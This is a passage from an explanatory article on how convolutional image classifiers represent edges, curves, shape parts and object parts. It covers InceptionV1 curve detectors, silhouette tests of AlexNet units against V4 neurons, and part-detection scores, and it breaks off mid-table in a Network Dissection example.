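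These combined units are called complex Gabor units, after the complex cells that neuroscientists found in the visual cortex. The ones in conv2d1 are less regular than this calculation, but they have the same structure, with positive weights from several Gabor filters in similar orientations and from their contrast-reversed partners. The filters in conv2d1 are 1 by 1, so they can't combine neighbouring positions. Apart from a pooling step between conv2d0 and conv2d1, the units' tolerance to shifts must come from combining channels. *Curve Detectors* reports that perpendicular lines in conv2d0 also inhibit the edge units in conv2d1.

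A complex Gabor unit gives up information about position and contrast but should keep its orientation. An orientation selectivity index measures how well it does so. Neuroscientists use several versions, and this one works for any tuning curve:

OSI = |Σ R(θ) · e^(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ)

Here R(θ) is the activation at orientation θ. Each activation becomes an arrow of length R pointing at the angle 2θ, and the index is the length of the arrows' sum divided by their total length. The angle is doubled because a line looks the same after half a turn. A unit that fires at only one orientation scores 1, and a unit that fires equally at all of them scores 0. With measurements at four orientations, the formula becomes

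OSI = √((R₀ − R₉₀)² + (R₄₅ − R₁₃₅)²) / (R₀ + R₄₅ + R₉₀ + R₁₃₅)

| Invented unit | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | OSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2/16 = 0.13 |

Both units respond most at 0°, but only A's activation is very informative about orientation. The index also depends on the bias. If B's bias were 3 lower, its activations would be 2, 1, 0 and 1, and its index would rise to 0.5 with the same weights. Some units in conv2d1 are more like B, with a Gabor-like pattern but little preference for one orientation.

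### Lines, combed edges and small curves

The filters in conv2d2 cover 3 by 3 positions, so they can detect spatial arrangements of edges. A line detector, for example, responds when the same orientation appears at several positions in a row. Units for tiny curves respond when the orientation changes slightly from one position to the next, and their feature visualisations show arcs made of short Gabor segments.

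*Curve Detectors* describes two kinds of curve unit in this layer. Concentric curve units respond best to several nested arcs with the same orientation and increasing radii. The authors believe these units help later curve detectors tolerate a wide range of radii. Combed edge units respond to a long line with several shorter lines sticking out at right angles. They also respond to curves, feed into later curve detectors, and contribute to the combing described in the previous section.

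Line detectors also use colour contrast as a second cue that a line is present. Olah and colleagues traced the weights to line detectors from colour-contrast units, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. They found that a change of colour across the line excites the line detector, whatever the hues are, and a change of colour along the line inhibits it.

Layer 3a has curve detectors similar to those in 3b, but they still have echoes, which are weaker responses to curves rotated by 180 degrees. The OSI is unsuitable for measuring echoes because it doubles the angle, which treats a curve and its half-turned copy as the same stimulus. For curves, the index should use e^(iθ) instead of e^(2iθ). For example, a hypothetical unit with activations of 8, 1, 0 and 1 for curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees has a single-angle index of 0.8 and a double-angle index of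 0.6. Adding an echo of 3 at 180 degrees lowers the single-angle index to 0.38 but raises the double-angle index to 0.69. An echo adds a second harmonic to the tuning curve, a component that repeats every half turn.

### How the weights build a curve

A small example shows why echoes might appear and how inhibition can remove them. Suppose a unit detects an arch (∩) using edge units at three positions in a row. At each position there are four edge units, one for each orientation, and each outputs 1 if its edge is present and 0 otherwise. The unit's weights are:

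| Position | Horizontal | Rising (/) | Vertical | Falling (\\) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| middle | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| right | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The positive weights follow the tangent of the arch, which is the direction of the curve at each point. It rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right. The negative weights are on the edges perpendicular to the tangent. With a bias of −1, the unit gives these pre-activations:

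| Stimulus | Left | Middle | Right | Pre-activation | If the negative weights were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arch (∩) | rising | horizontal | falling | 5 | 5 |
| arch with its left third hidden | none | horizontal | falling | 3 | 3 |
| straight horizontal line | horizontal | horizontal | horizontal | 1 | 1 |
| bowl (∪) | falling | horizontal | rising | −3 | 1 |
| rising stripes everywhere | rising | rising | rising | −1 | 1 |
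| blank | none | none | none | −1 | −1 |

Without its negative weights, the unit would respond weakly to a bowl, because an arch and a bowl are both level in the middle. An edge has an orientation but does not bend to either side, so an arc rotated by 180 degrees still matches part of the pattern. This partial match is a plausible source of the echoes in the early layers. With the negative weights, a bowl suppresses the unit more than a blank image does. The learned curve detectors in 3b behave the same way.

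The units in 3b have better inputs than those in this example, since the small curve detectors in 3a already respond more to one direction of bending than the other. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examined the weights between these early curve detectors and the full ones. When an early and a full detector have the same orientation, the 5 by 5 grid of weights between them has strong positive values in the shape of the curve, surrounded by zero or small negative values. In effect, the unit in 3b detects a small arc at each point along a larger arc. When the early detector has the opposing orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. If the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the small arc fits better.

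A calculation with invented numbers shows how inhibition from opposing curves affects the echoes. Suppose an early curve detector outputs 4 for its preferred arc and 1 for the same arc rotated 180 degrees. At each of five points along the curve, a later unit has a weight of +1 from the early detector for its own orientation and −1 from the one for the opposite orientation. The later unit's preferred curve gives 5 × (4 − 1) = 15. The rotated curve gives 5 × (1 − 4) = −15, which the ReLU turns into 0. With only the excitatory weights, the totals would be 20 and 5, and the echo would pass to the next layer. This inhibition is therefore probably a large part of why the 3b units have no echoes.

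The curve detectors also receive input from line detectors in 3a and, through many small connections, from other units, which complicates this account. The published 5 by 5 weights also rely on the previous section's shortcut of ignoring a ReLU.

### Why the network learns rotated copies

Equivariance means that changing the input in some way changes the output in a corresponding way. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if

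f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Convolution makes a network equivariant to translation, or shifts of the image. *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) gives this as an example of prior knowledge that designers build into a network's architecture. If an edge moves three pixels to the right, its stripe of high values in the channel moves with it. This follows from the rule that the weight between two units depends only on their relative position:

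W[(x₁, y₁, a) → (x₂, y₂, b)] = W[(x₁ + Δx, y₁ + Δy, a) → (x₂ + Δx, y₂ + Δy, b)]

where a and b are the channels. In practice, pooling and the borders of the image weaken the symmetry.

The architecture has no such rule for rotation. The small filter from the first section misses horizontal edges. To detect them, the network needs a second filter with a row of −1s, a row of 0s and a row of 1s. The architecture does not connect the two filters, so the network has to learn each one separately from the vertical and horizontal edges in the training photographs.

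*Co-Attentive Equivariant Neural Networks* (2019) points out that learning rotated copies of a filter separately wastes parameters. It also notes that if a network happens to learn such copies, the channels together become equivariant to rotation, even though each channel alone is not. With ten curve detectors, the output at one position is a list of ten activations. If the detectors were exact copies spaced 36 degrees apart, turning the image by 36 degrees would give the same ten numbers, each moved one place along the list.

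Olah and colleagues found families of rotated units throughout the early layers of InceptionV1, including detectors for edges, lines, curves and high-low frequency boundaries. Line detectors only need to cover 180 degrees of rotation, and some units for hatched textures only 90. In the middle layers, rotated families become less common, and mirrored pairs, such as units for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common.

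The symmetry extends to the weights. If T turns every unit into its rotated counterpart, then

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b))

Four early curve detectors and four later ones, each set spaced 90 degrees apart, form 16 pairs with 25 weights each, or 400 weights in total. If the weights depend only on the angle between the two units, the 16 pairs share four patterns, one each for 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and 100 numbers describe them all. A researcher who understands how one early unit excites the later unit in its own orientation and inhibits the opposite one can rotate the grid of weights to get the corresponding connections for the other three orientations.

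Olah and colleagues chose these four pairs for their clean weights and even spacing, so the rest of the family probably fits less well. An exact fit is impossible because a square grid of weights only maps onto itself when rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. The ten curve detectors in 3b are also unevenly spaced, with gaps between some of them. Some units may be wired differently, which a researcher would miss by assuming that they match the rest.

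Circle detectors in later layers receive input from curve detectors in every orientation, each at the place on the rim where its curve belongs. Rotating the image changes which curve detectors are active but leaves their total activity roughly unchanged, so the circle detector responds about the same at any rotation. In layer 3a, the network builds small circle detectors from tiny curves, and in 4a it builds large ones in the same way from the curves of 3b.

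To test whether they had understood these families, Olah and colleagues trained a new network on ImageNet with rotation built in. They forced half of its units to have 16 rotated copies and the other half to be insensitive to rotation. Its accuracy was very poor because nobody had tuned it, but at the depth of 3b it learned detectors for curves, boundaries, oriented fur and sharp protruding curves, all of which also exist in InceptionV1. The design guaranteed the rotated copies but did not require the copied shape to be a curve, so the result is evidence that curves are a useful feature for this task and not an accident of one training run. However, the team judged the resemblance by eye, which gives little indication of how closely the two sets of units match.

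*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measured learned symmetry without looking for families of channels by hand. It compared translation and rotation equivariance in networks with and without built-in equivariance. Networks with more translation equivariance in their intermediate layers tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. This result is a correlation and concerns translation, so it doesn't show that rotated curve detectors improve accuracy.

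### The hand-built network

An accurate account of the weights should let someone write working weights from it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tests this by building a small network by hand and comparing it with InceptionV1. The hand-built network has hundreds of units across five layers, and a short Python program filled in its weights. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, calls it a "clean room" reimplementation, a software term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without copying the code.

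The design follows the steps above. Gabor filters feed into simple line units, which feed into detectors for lines and small curves, which feed into the final curve detectors. Each family contains rotated copies of one template, so the author only had to choose a few patterns of excitation and inhibition. The program then rotated these patterns to produce about 50,000 weights, without any training on images.

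The hand-built curve detectors approximated the learned ones in tests on drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. But the hand-built network leaves out much of what makes the learned detectors useful on photographs. It does not reproduce their tolerance of different colours and textures, and it has no counterpart to the colour-contrast weights that help InceptionV1's line detectors.

This result is good evidence that the proposed mechanism is sufficient, because a network built from a description that omitted a necessary step would have failed to respond to curves. It also shows that the network can respond roughly correctly to drawn curves without the thousands of learned weights that the description leaves out.

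A working hand-built network does not show that InceptionV1 uses the same mechanism, since there are many ways to build a curve detector. *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* describes a quite different one from vision science. Its "arclets" each consist of three Gabor filters placed along a circle, and they come in six scales and thirteen curvatures, including zero. The filters compete to represent each piece of an outline, and the results agree well with human perception. Even if arclets and InceptionV1 responded similarly to drawn arcs, that would not show that InceptionV1 contains arclets. The learned weights are stronger evidence about its mechanism. They show excitation along the tangent and inhibition from opposing curves, and the pattern repeats under rotation. The hand-built network confirms that weights arranged this way have the effect the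 researchers describe.

The case that the units respond only to curves is weaker. A hand-built curve detector has no second function unless its author adds one, and comparing it with the learned unit on drawn curves alone would not reveal a second function in the learned unit. The weights help because they include every possible influence from the previous layer. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights that anything else makes the units fire, but they acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many small weights.

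Small weights can matter when there are enough of them. A unit in 3b has 6,400 weights when written in terms of 3a. Suppose that 40 of them equal 1 and the other 6,360 have a size of 0.02, with random signs. If every input fires at 1, the large weights contribute 40 and the small ones typically add or subtract about 1.6 (0.02 × √6,360). An image that activated only the inputs with small positive weights would contribute about 64, more than the 40 a curve contributes through the large weights. Photographs may never produce such a pattern, but inspecting the large weights alone can't rule it out.

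As Olah argues, researchers can understand the weights only once they understand the units the weights come from. A positive weight from an early curve detector means "a small arc here excites the 3b unit" only if the early detector responds to small arcs and little else. If it also responds to some texture, that texture will excite the 3b unit through the same weight. Researchers therefore have to show that the units at every layer each respond to little besides one feature, but the taxonomy is based on only a brief inspection of many of those units.

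A more demanding test of a hand-built circuit is to replace the learned units with it and measure the classifier's accuracy on photographs. The later layers then receive the hand-built units' responses to fur, shadows and cluttered backgrounds, so any omission that affects the predictions should lower the accuracy. Tests on drawn curves and readings of the weights don't show how much the classifier relies on the parts of the learned units' responses that the account leaves out.

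## Silhouette tests of AlexNet units for corners and bulges at particular positions

Pospisil and colleagues tested AlexNet with silhouettes that Pasupathy and Connor had designed for a 2001 study of monkeys, eleven years before the network existed. Nobody had chosen the shapes to suit AlexNet's units, so a unit could fail the test. By contrast, the researchers who studied InceptionV1's curve detectors drew their test curves after feature visualisation had suggested what the units respond to.

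Pasupathy and Connor recorded 109 neurons in V4. According to *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation*, no neuron preferred a single overall shape. Each responded to very different shapes, but for most neurons those shapes had a similar piece of boundary at the same position. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) still describes many V4 neurons as tuned to convex or concave curvature at a particular angle from the shape's centre.

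The test set had 51 closed shapes, each shown at up to eight rotations. Symmetrical shapes needed fewer (a circle needed only one), so there were 362 images in total. The silhouettes were white on black and at most 32 pixels across, in an image 227 pixels wide. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5, and three fully connected layers, FC6 to FC8, the last of which gives the class scores. In the convolutional layers, the researchers tested only the unit at the centre of each channel, since the channel's other units share its filter. With the fully connected units, the total was 22,096. They drew no conclusions about Conv1 because its filters are only 11 pixels wide, too small to contain most of the silhouettes.

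### The angular-position-and-curvature model

The angular-position-and-curvature (APC) model describes a unit by the piece of boundary that it prefers. It ignores pixels and treats a silhouette as a list of boundary pieces, each with two numbers. The curvature c runs from −1 for a sharp concavity to +1 for a sharp convex point. The angle a gives the direction of the piece from the shape's centre, with 0° to the right and 90° at the top. The predicted response to silhouette i is

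R_i = k · max_j [ exp(−(c_ij − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(a_ij − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

where j runs over the boundary pieces. The unit prefers curvature μ_c at angle μ_a, and σ_c and σ_a set how quickly the response falls as a piece departs from each preference. The constant k scales the result.

For example, a unit with μ_c = 1, σ_c = 0.4, μ_a = 45°, σ_a = 25° and k = 1 prefers a sharp point at the upper right. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* shows a similar preference in a V4 neuron from Pasupathy and Connor's recordings. The two silhouettes below are the same drop, with one sharp point and three gently rounded sides. The point is at the upper right in one and at the upper left in the other.

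| Drop's point | Boundary piece | Curvature | Angle | Curvature factor | Angle factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper right | point | 1.0 | 45° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| upper right | side | 0.3 | 135° | 0.22 | 0.002 | <0.001 |
| upper right | side | 0.3 | 225° | 0.22 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| upper right | side | 0.3 | 315° | 0.22 | 0.002 | <0.001 |
| upper left | point | 1.0 | 135° | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
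| upper left | side | 0.3 | 225° | 0.22 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| upper left | side | 0.3 | 315° | 0.22 | 0.002 | <0.001 |
| upper left | side | 0.3 | 45° | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |

The model keeps only the largest product, so it predicts a response of 1 to the first drop and 0.22 to the second. The second response comes from the rounded side, which is now at the upper right, and the point contributes nothing. A star with a point at the upper right would also score 1, regardless of its other points. The model can therefore account for neurons that respond to very different shapes with one part in common.

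To fit a unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values of each of the four preference parameters, or 65,536 combinations. They kept the combination whose predictions had the highest correlation, r, with the unit's 362 responses. A correlation of 1 means the predictions follow the responses perfectly. The share of the variation in responses that the model explains is r², which is 25% at r = 0.5 and 58% at r = 0.76.

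### Fits by layer, and an untrained network

The fit improved only modestly with depth. In every layer from Conv2 to FC8, the model fitted the median unit somewhat better than it fitted the median V4 neuron, whose correlation was 0.48. However, a neuron's response to the same image varies slightly from one presentation to the next, and the monkeys saw most shapes only three to five times. This noise lowers the correlation for V4, while AlexNet's responses have no noise. After the researchers corrected for it, the median correlation was higher for V4 than for any layer of AlexNet.

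Pospisil and colleagues do not give a single figure for the share of units that match V4, and any such figure would depend heavily on the correlation threshold. In an untrained network with AlexNet's architecture and random weights, about 14% of units still had correlations above 0.5 with the model. These units fitted the model at least as well as the median V4 neuron did before the noise correction, but none reached the highest correlations in the trained network or in V4. A moderate fit is therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned to detect a shape part, and only the strong fits depend on training.

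The model allowed 65,536 combinations, so it might have fitted almost any set of responses. To check this, the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the 362 silhouettes and fitted them again. The correlation was above 0.07 in 99% of units before shuffling and below 0.07 in 99% afterwards, so the good fits come from real patterns in the responses.

They also compared AlexNet with the neurons directly by searching all its units for the one whose responses best matched each of the 109 neurons. They chose the unit using four fifths of the data and scored it on the rest. The chosen unit predicted its neuron better than the APC model did for 53 neurons, and the APC model did better for the other 56. The difference was statistically significant for only 21 neurons. When they removed the part of each neuron's responses that the APC model explained, the median correlation between the best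 unit and the remainder was 0.29, compared with 0.47 between the APC model and the original responses. For most neurons, AlexNet's units and the APC model explain much the same part of the response.

Feature visualisation produces an image for any unit, and a researcher then has to decide what the image shows. In the silhouette test, a unit can fail by responding to too few of the shapes. Of the units tested, 13% responded to none of the shapes and another 7% responded to only one. The researchers excluded these and any others whose responses fell outside the range of sparseness found in V4. The remaining units all received the same 362 images, so their scores can be compared with each other and with those of an untrained network and of neurons.

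### Moving the silhouettes

A good fit on centred silhouettes does not show whether the unit in the example responds to a point at the upper right of an object or to anything pointed in the upper right of its receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it. The two places are the same when the object is centred. To tell these possibilities apart, Pospisil and colleagues moved the whole set of silhouettes sideways in steps of two pixels and checked whether each unit still responded most strongly to the same shapes.

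They measured this with a translation-invariance score:

TI = Σ_{i≠j} Cov(p_i, p_j) / Σ_{i≠j} SD(p_i) · SD(p_j)

Here p_i is the list of responses to every silhouette at position i, Cov is the covariance and SD the standard deviation. With only two positions, TI is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. Suppose a unit's responses to three silhouettes are 6, 3 and 0 at the centre. If they become 4, 2 and 0 after a shift, the responses are weaker but in the same order, and TI is 1. If they instead become 2, 4 and 0, TI is 0.5. With more than two positions, TI gives more weight to positions where responses vary strongly.

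A good fit with the silhouettes in one position does not show that a unit will prefer the same shapes when they move. The responses of unit 113 in Conv2 fit a preference for a sharp point at the upper left. When the researchers moved the silhouettes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but the order of its responses to the shapes was almost unrelated to the original order.

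Translation invariance increased much more steeply with depth than the fit did. The median unit's invariance roughly matched or exceeded the median for 39 V4 neurons from a separate experiment only from Conv5 onwards. Scores were far lower in the untrained network, so convolution and pooling alone do not produce this invariance. Although a channel's response moves with the object, a single unit's preferences can change as the object moves across its fixed receptive field.

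On fit and invariance together, many FC7 units did better than the average V4 neuron, while most Conv2 units were far from the best neurons. The top unit, FC7-3591, came close to a hypothetical ideal neuron that combined the best fit from one monkey study with the best invariance from the other.

### The same units on photographs

Pospisil and colleagues then took the ten units in each layer with the best combination of fit and invariance and found which of 50,000 photographs activated them most. The table gives the fitted values for six of these units.

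| Unit | r | Preferred curvature | Preferred angle | Angular width (σ_a) | TI | Photographs with the highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2-113 | 0.76 | 0.9 | 134° | 22° | 0.70 | lines in one orientation |
| Conv3-156 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 337° | 171° | 0.79 | lower borders of light objects, especially dog paws |
| Conv4-203 | 0.71 | 0.2 | 292° | 171° | 0.77 | vehicle wheels |
| Conv5-144 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 89° | 30° | 0.89 | wolf ears and steeples |
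| Conv5-161 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 112° | 87° | 0.85 | rounded tops of white dog heads |
| FC7-3591 | 0.78 | −0.1 | 112° | 44° | 0.89 | starfish, and ears pointing up |

Of the six units, Conv5-144 is the most convincing detector of an oriented shape part. The silhouettes indicate that it responds to a sharp point at the top, and the photographs are consistent with this. The model's predicted response halves when the point is 35° away from the preferred angle. The researchers suggest that the unit may help distinguish dog breeds with pointed ears from those without, but they did not test this by removing the unit.

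A high correlation does not always mean that the angle matters. With an angular width of 171°, the model predicts that a piece of boundary on the opposite side of the shape still produces 57% of the peak response. This is consistent with Conv4-203's response to whole circles, but it describes Conv3-156 less well, because the photographs suggest a clear preference for lower borders that the fitted values do not capture.

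The photographs also provide a simpler explanation for Conv2-113, which is that it responds to lines in one orientation and texture running roughly at right angles to them suppresses it. Silhouettes with long edges that taper to a point at the upper left happen to contain such lines. Other well-fitting units in Conv2 responded as strongly to the texture of a bedspread or a cushion as to the edge of an object. Pospisil and colleagues therefore consider Conv3 to Conv5 the most useful layers for studying boundary curvature, even though FC7 scored better.

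The best photograph activated the selected units about twice as strongly as the best silhouette in Conv2 to Conv4, four to five times as strongly in the fully connected layers FC6 and FC7, and more than eight times as strongly in FC8. Some of this gap is inevitable, because a search through 50,000 photographs finds more extreme cases than a search through 362 silhouettes. But the increase with depth suggests that later units also depend on colour, texture or background. Of the ten selected units in FC8, five were scores for animals with upright ears or horns, such as the red wolf and the impala, and five were for rounded things such as golf balls and bathing caps. Shape contributes to these scores, but a red wolf unit is not simply a detector of pointed ears.

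### Simpler explanations, and filled shapes against outlines

One alternative to curvature is the image's power spectrum, the amount of striped pattern it contains at each orientation and stripe width, regardless of position. Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair (2014) compared a spectral model of V4 neurons with the APC model and found evidence against the spectral one. This is expected because turning an image by 180° leaves its power spectrum unchanged, so a spectral model predicts the same response to a drop pointing up and a drop pointing down. This also counts against a spectral explanation of AlexNet units with a narrow preferred angle, such as Conv5-144.

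The APC model may also be too simple. It predicts a unit's response from the single best-matching piece of boundary and ignores the rest, including pieces that suppress the unit. *Learning a model of shape selectivity in V4 cells* (2021) argues that several parts of a shape contribute to a V4 neuron's response and that a single Gaussian misses the interactions between distant parts. If AlexNet's units are similar, the fit may identify one part that drives a unit and leave out others that the response also depends on.

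Comparing filled shapes with their outlines challenges the APC model more directly, because the two have the same curvature at the same angles and the model therefore predicts the same response to both. Popovkina and colleagues tested this prediction on V4 neurons in 2019. According to *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, they recorded 43 neurons in two monkeys, using filled shapes from the same set and matching outlines whose interior was the colour of the background. Popovkina (2017), in *Neural encoding of object properties and task-dependent changes*, had already reported that most V4 neurons responded differently to shapes with and without an interior.

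*Neural Encoding of Edge and Surface Properties in Macaque Visual Area V4*, a master's thesis from 2026, repeats the comparison with five kinds of fill and 154 neurons from one monkey. By its criteria, 69 neurons (45%) were selective for fill. Of these, 33 preferred filled shapes and 27 preferred outlines. Still, 71% of the 69 had significantly consistent shape preferences in at least one comparison between a filled and an outlined version, though one match among several comparisons is a lenient standard. There was no consistency between any two kinds of fill in 26%.

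Pospisil and colleagues used only filled white silhouettes, so their results cannot show whether an AlexNet unit responds to the boundary or to the bright area inside it. A unit that responds to a bright region with a rounded top could fit the APC model well without responding to an outline of the same shape. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 did respond to both filled and outlined curves, but AlexNet's units may not. White silhouettes also miss units that respond more strongly to dark objects, as the researchers acknowledge.

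A unit that matches a V4 neuron on silhouettes may still differ from it in other ways. Kim, Bair and Pasupathy (2019), in *Neural Coding for Shape and Texture in Macaque Area V4*, found that V4 neurons range from strong tuning for boundary curvature to strong tuning for texture. Uniform silhouettes have no texture, so they can't test for texture tuning.

*Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4* (Wube, Majaj and Oleskiw, 2026) extends the comparison to ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, but uses a different test. The researchers trained linear classifiers to identify silhouettes from the activity of many V4 neurons at once, and then from the layers of several networks. Classifiers trained on V4 activity identified natural shapes twice as accurately as synthetic shapes without natural cues. AlexNet and VGG showed a small advantage for natural shapes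 in some intermediate layers. In ConvNeXt, which the conference abstract calls a transformer, accuracy rose by 43.5% with natural local cues, such as curvature, and by 63.1% with global ones. A linear classifier can combine information from many units, so ConvNeXt could show these gains even if no single unit prefers a particular curvature at a particular angle.

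## Wheels, rims and bases: testing channels against labelled object parts

Wheels are harder to isolate than curves and silhouettes, which researchers can draw, because a wheel in a photograph appears with a car, a road and a shadow. The early evidence that classifiers have channels for such parts came from visual inspection. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used what they called a deconvolutional network to pass a channel's activation backwards through a classifier's layers and recover the pattern of pixels that produced it. They showed these patterns next to the photographs that activated each channel most. For some channels, the photographs shared an object part, such as a wheel.

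Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, considered this evidence too casual. The few images that activate a channel most strongly can all contain wheels even if the channel also responds to many other things. They therefore measured how well each channel detects parts across a whole set of photographs in which people had marked the parts.

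### Turning a filter into a part detector

The photographs came from PASCAL-Part, a dataset with hand-drawn outlines of object parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues reduced its labels to 105 parts in 16 object classes. They merged labels that differed only in position, so a car's front-left and back-left wheels both became "car wheel". As a result, their scores cannot show whether a filter responds more strongly to one side or one direction.

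Their main network was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned to detect 20 kinds of object. They tested each filter on each part in four steps:

1. Crop the photograph to an object of the right class, such as a bicycle, and run the crop through the network.
2. Treat every local peak in the filter's channel as a detection, with the activation as its score.
3. Predict a box around the part from the position of the peak and the nine activations around it, using a linear formula fitted to that filter and that part.
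4. Count the detection as correct if the area shared by the box and the marked part is at least 0.4 of the area they cover together.

The final score is average precision (AP). To calculate it, an experimenter ranks the detections by activation and goes down the list, recording at each newly found wheel the proportion of detections so far that are correct. AP is the average of these proportions over all the wheels, with 0 for any wheel the filter missed. For example, if there are four wheels and the ranked detections are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the proportions are 1, 1 and 0.75, the missed wheel counts as 0, and the AP is 2.75/4, or 69%.

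The best single filter for each part had a mean AP of 6.1% without the fitted formula from the third step and 19.0% with it. The formula helps because a unit in layer 5 receives input from most of the object, so its receptive field rarely fits a part closely. The researchers also searched for combinations of filters that worked well together, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best candidates. This raised the mean to 24.2%. Using every filter in the layer lowered it to 9.2%, because the irrelevant filters produced so many false detections.

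| Part | Best single filter in layer 5 (AP, %) | Best combination (AP, %) | Filters combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse torso | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| bicycle wheel | 57.1 | 63.2 | 16 |
| cat head | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| horse leg | 23.4 | 33.0 | 14 |
| bottle cap | 6.6 | 11.2 | 15 |
| bicycle chainwheel | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6 |
| person's foot | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count a part as "emerging" if the best combination in layer 5 has an AP above 30%. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerge, a number they call modest given how much help they gave the network. For 71 parts, a combination found more than half of the examples, but it often fired on other things too. AlexNet trained only to classify ImageNet photographs did almost as well as the fine-tuned version, with a mean of 23.2%, so the result does not depend much on the detection training. A version trained to recognise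 scenes did worse, with a mean of 18.1%.

Wheels were among the highest-scoring parts, and they are stronger evidence than their AP alone suggests. The best filter for bicycle wheels rises from 14.2% in the first layer to 57.1% in the fifth. The fitted formula cannot explain this increase by itself, because it was used at every layer. For horse torsos, the best first-layer filter already scored 48.7%, and the score rises by only 16.5 points by the fifth layer. First-layer filters are only 11 pixels wide and scored zero without the formula. But the formula includes the peak's position, and a torso fills much of any crop of a horse, so the formula can place a reasonable box from very little information.

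Larger parts also generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's relative size and its AP. Bicycle and motorbike wheels were exceptions, scoring around 60% although they cover only about a fifth of the object. Car wheels scored lower, at about 39% for a combination of some 16 filters.

### What people saw in the same filters

PASCAL-Part has no labels for many parts, including car door handles, so a filter that matches none of the labelled parts could still respond to an unlabelled one. In a second experiment, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked two annotators about each of the 256 filters in layer 5, separately for each of the 16 classes. The annotators looked at the ten crops that activated the filter most, with the active regions highlighted. If the highlighted regions covered the same concept in at least seven crops, the annotators named it. On the questions that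 both answered, they chose the same type of answer 79% of the time.

For an average class, 7% of the filters (about 18) responded to a part. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, including colours, pieces of parts and groups of parts. The annotators could not name a consistent subject for most filters.

Annotators judged that 59 of the PASCAL-Part parts emerged in the same filters, compared with 34 by AP in the first experiment. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of only the ten strongest crops, which leaves out false detections and weaker examples. They suspect that the same selection made the early visualisations so convincing. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 30% of InceptionV1's units quite well, and about 80% in the early layers. His estimate is more favourable, but it measures something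 different, since it includes edges, textures and any other description his team found satisfactory.

Some filters responded to a similar part in several classes, such as the wheels of cars and bicycles, but others did not. One filter responded to wheels in cars, legs in cows and paws in cats, so an annotator who saw only the car crops would have called it a wheel detector.

### Which filters the classifier relied on

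To find out which filters mattered, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each filter's channel to zero and measured the average drop in the class score over all images of the class. They called a filter discriminative if its drop exceeded two standard deviations of the drops for all 256 filters. Each class had an average of 9 discriminative filters.

Finding 9 discriminative filters is weak evidence by itself, because the threshold is relative. If the drops followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 6 of 256 filters would exceed it by chance. Removing the filters in groups gives stronger evidence. Removing the discriminative filters lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by only 28.8. The two drops add up to more than the original score, so the filters' effects are not independent.

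About 40% of the discriminative filters responded to a part, compared with 7% of all filters. Another 30% of the discriminative filters responded to something other than a part or background, mostly pieces or groups of parts, and 18% responded to nothing that anyone could name. For an average class, about 4 of the 18 part filters were individually important. The other 14 may be redundant, or the network may use them mainly for other classes.

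For bicycles, the most discriminative filters all fired on wheels. The researchers also blacked out one part at a time in the photographs, and only covering the wheel lowered the bicycle score much. This is a conservative test because the black shape keeps the wheel's round outline. The doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and the windows mattered most for buses, perhaps because bus wheels are often hidden in these photographs.

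Some of the bicycle filters responded only to one region of the wheel, such as the bottom. These were the closest the experiment came to finding filters for an oriented shape part. The bottom of a tyre is an arc in one orientation, so a filter that responds to it might resemble a curve detector that also depends on spokes or the ground. But the researchers did not rotate the wheels or vary their size, so the filter might equally respond to any lower edge of a bicycle.

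### Overlap scores, and labels without a direction

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, asks which of many labels best matches each channel. It uses Broden, a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, of which 234 are object parts. As Fong and Vedaldi describe the method in *Net2Vec*, the experimenter first finds the threshold that a channel's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. The region above the threshold in image x, enlarged to the size of the labels, is the channel's mask M_k(x). If L_c(x) is the region that people labelled with concept c, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

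IoU = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. Here is the calculation for a hypothetical channel and the label "wheel".

| Image | Wheel pixels | Mask pixels | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car from the side | 400 | 300 | 240 | 460 |
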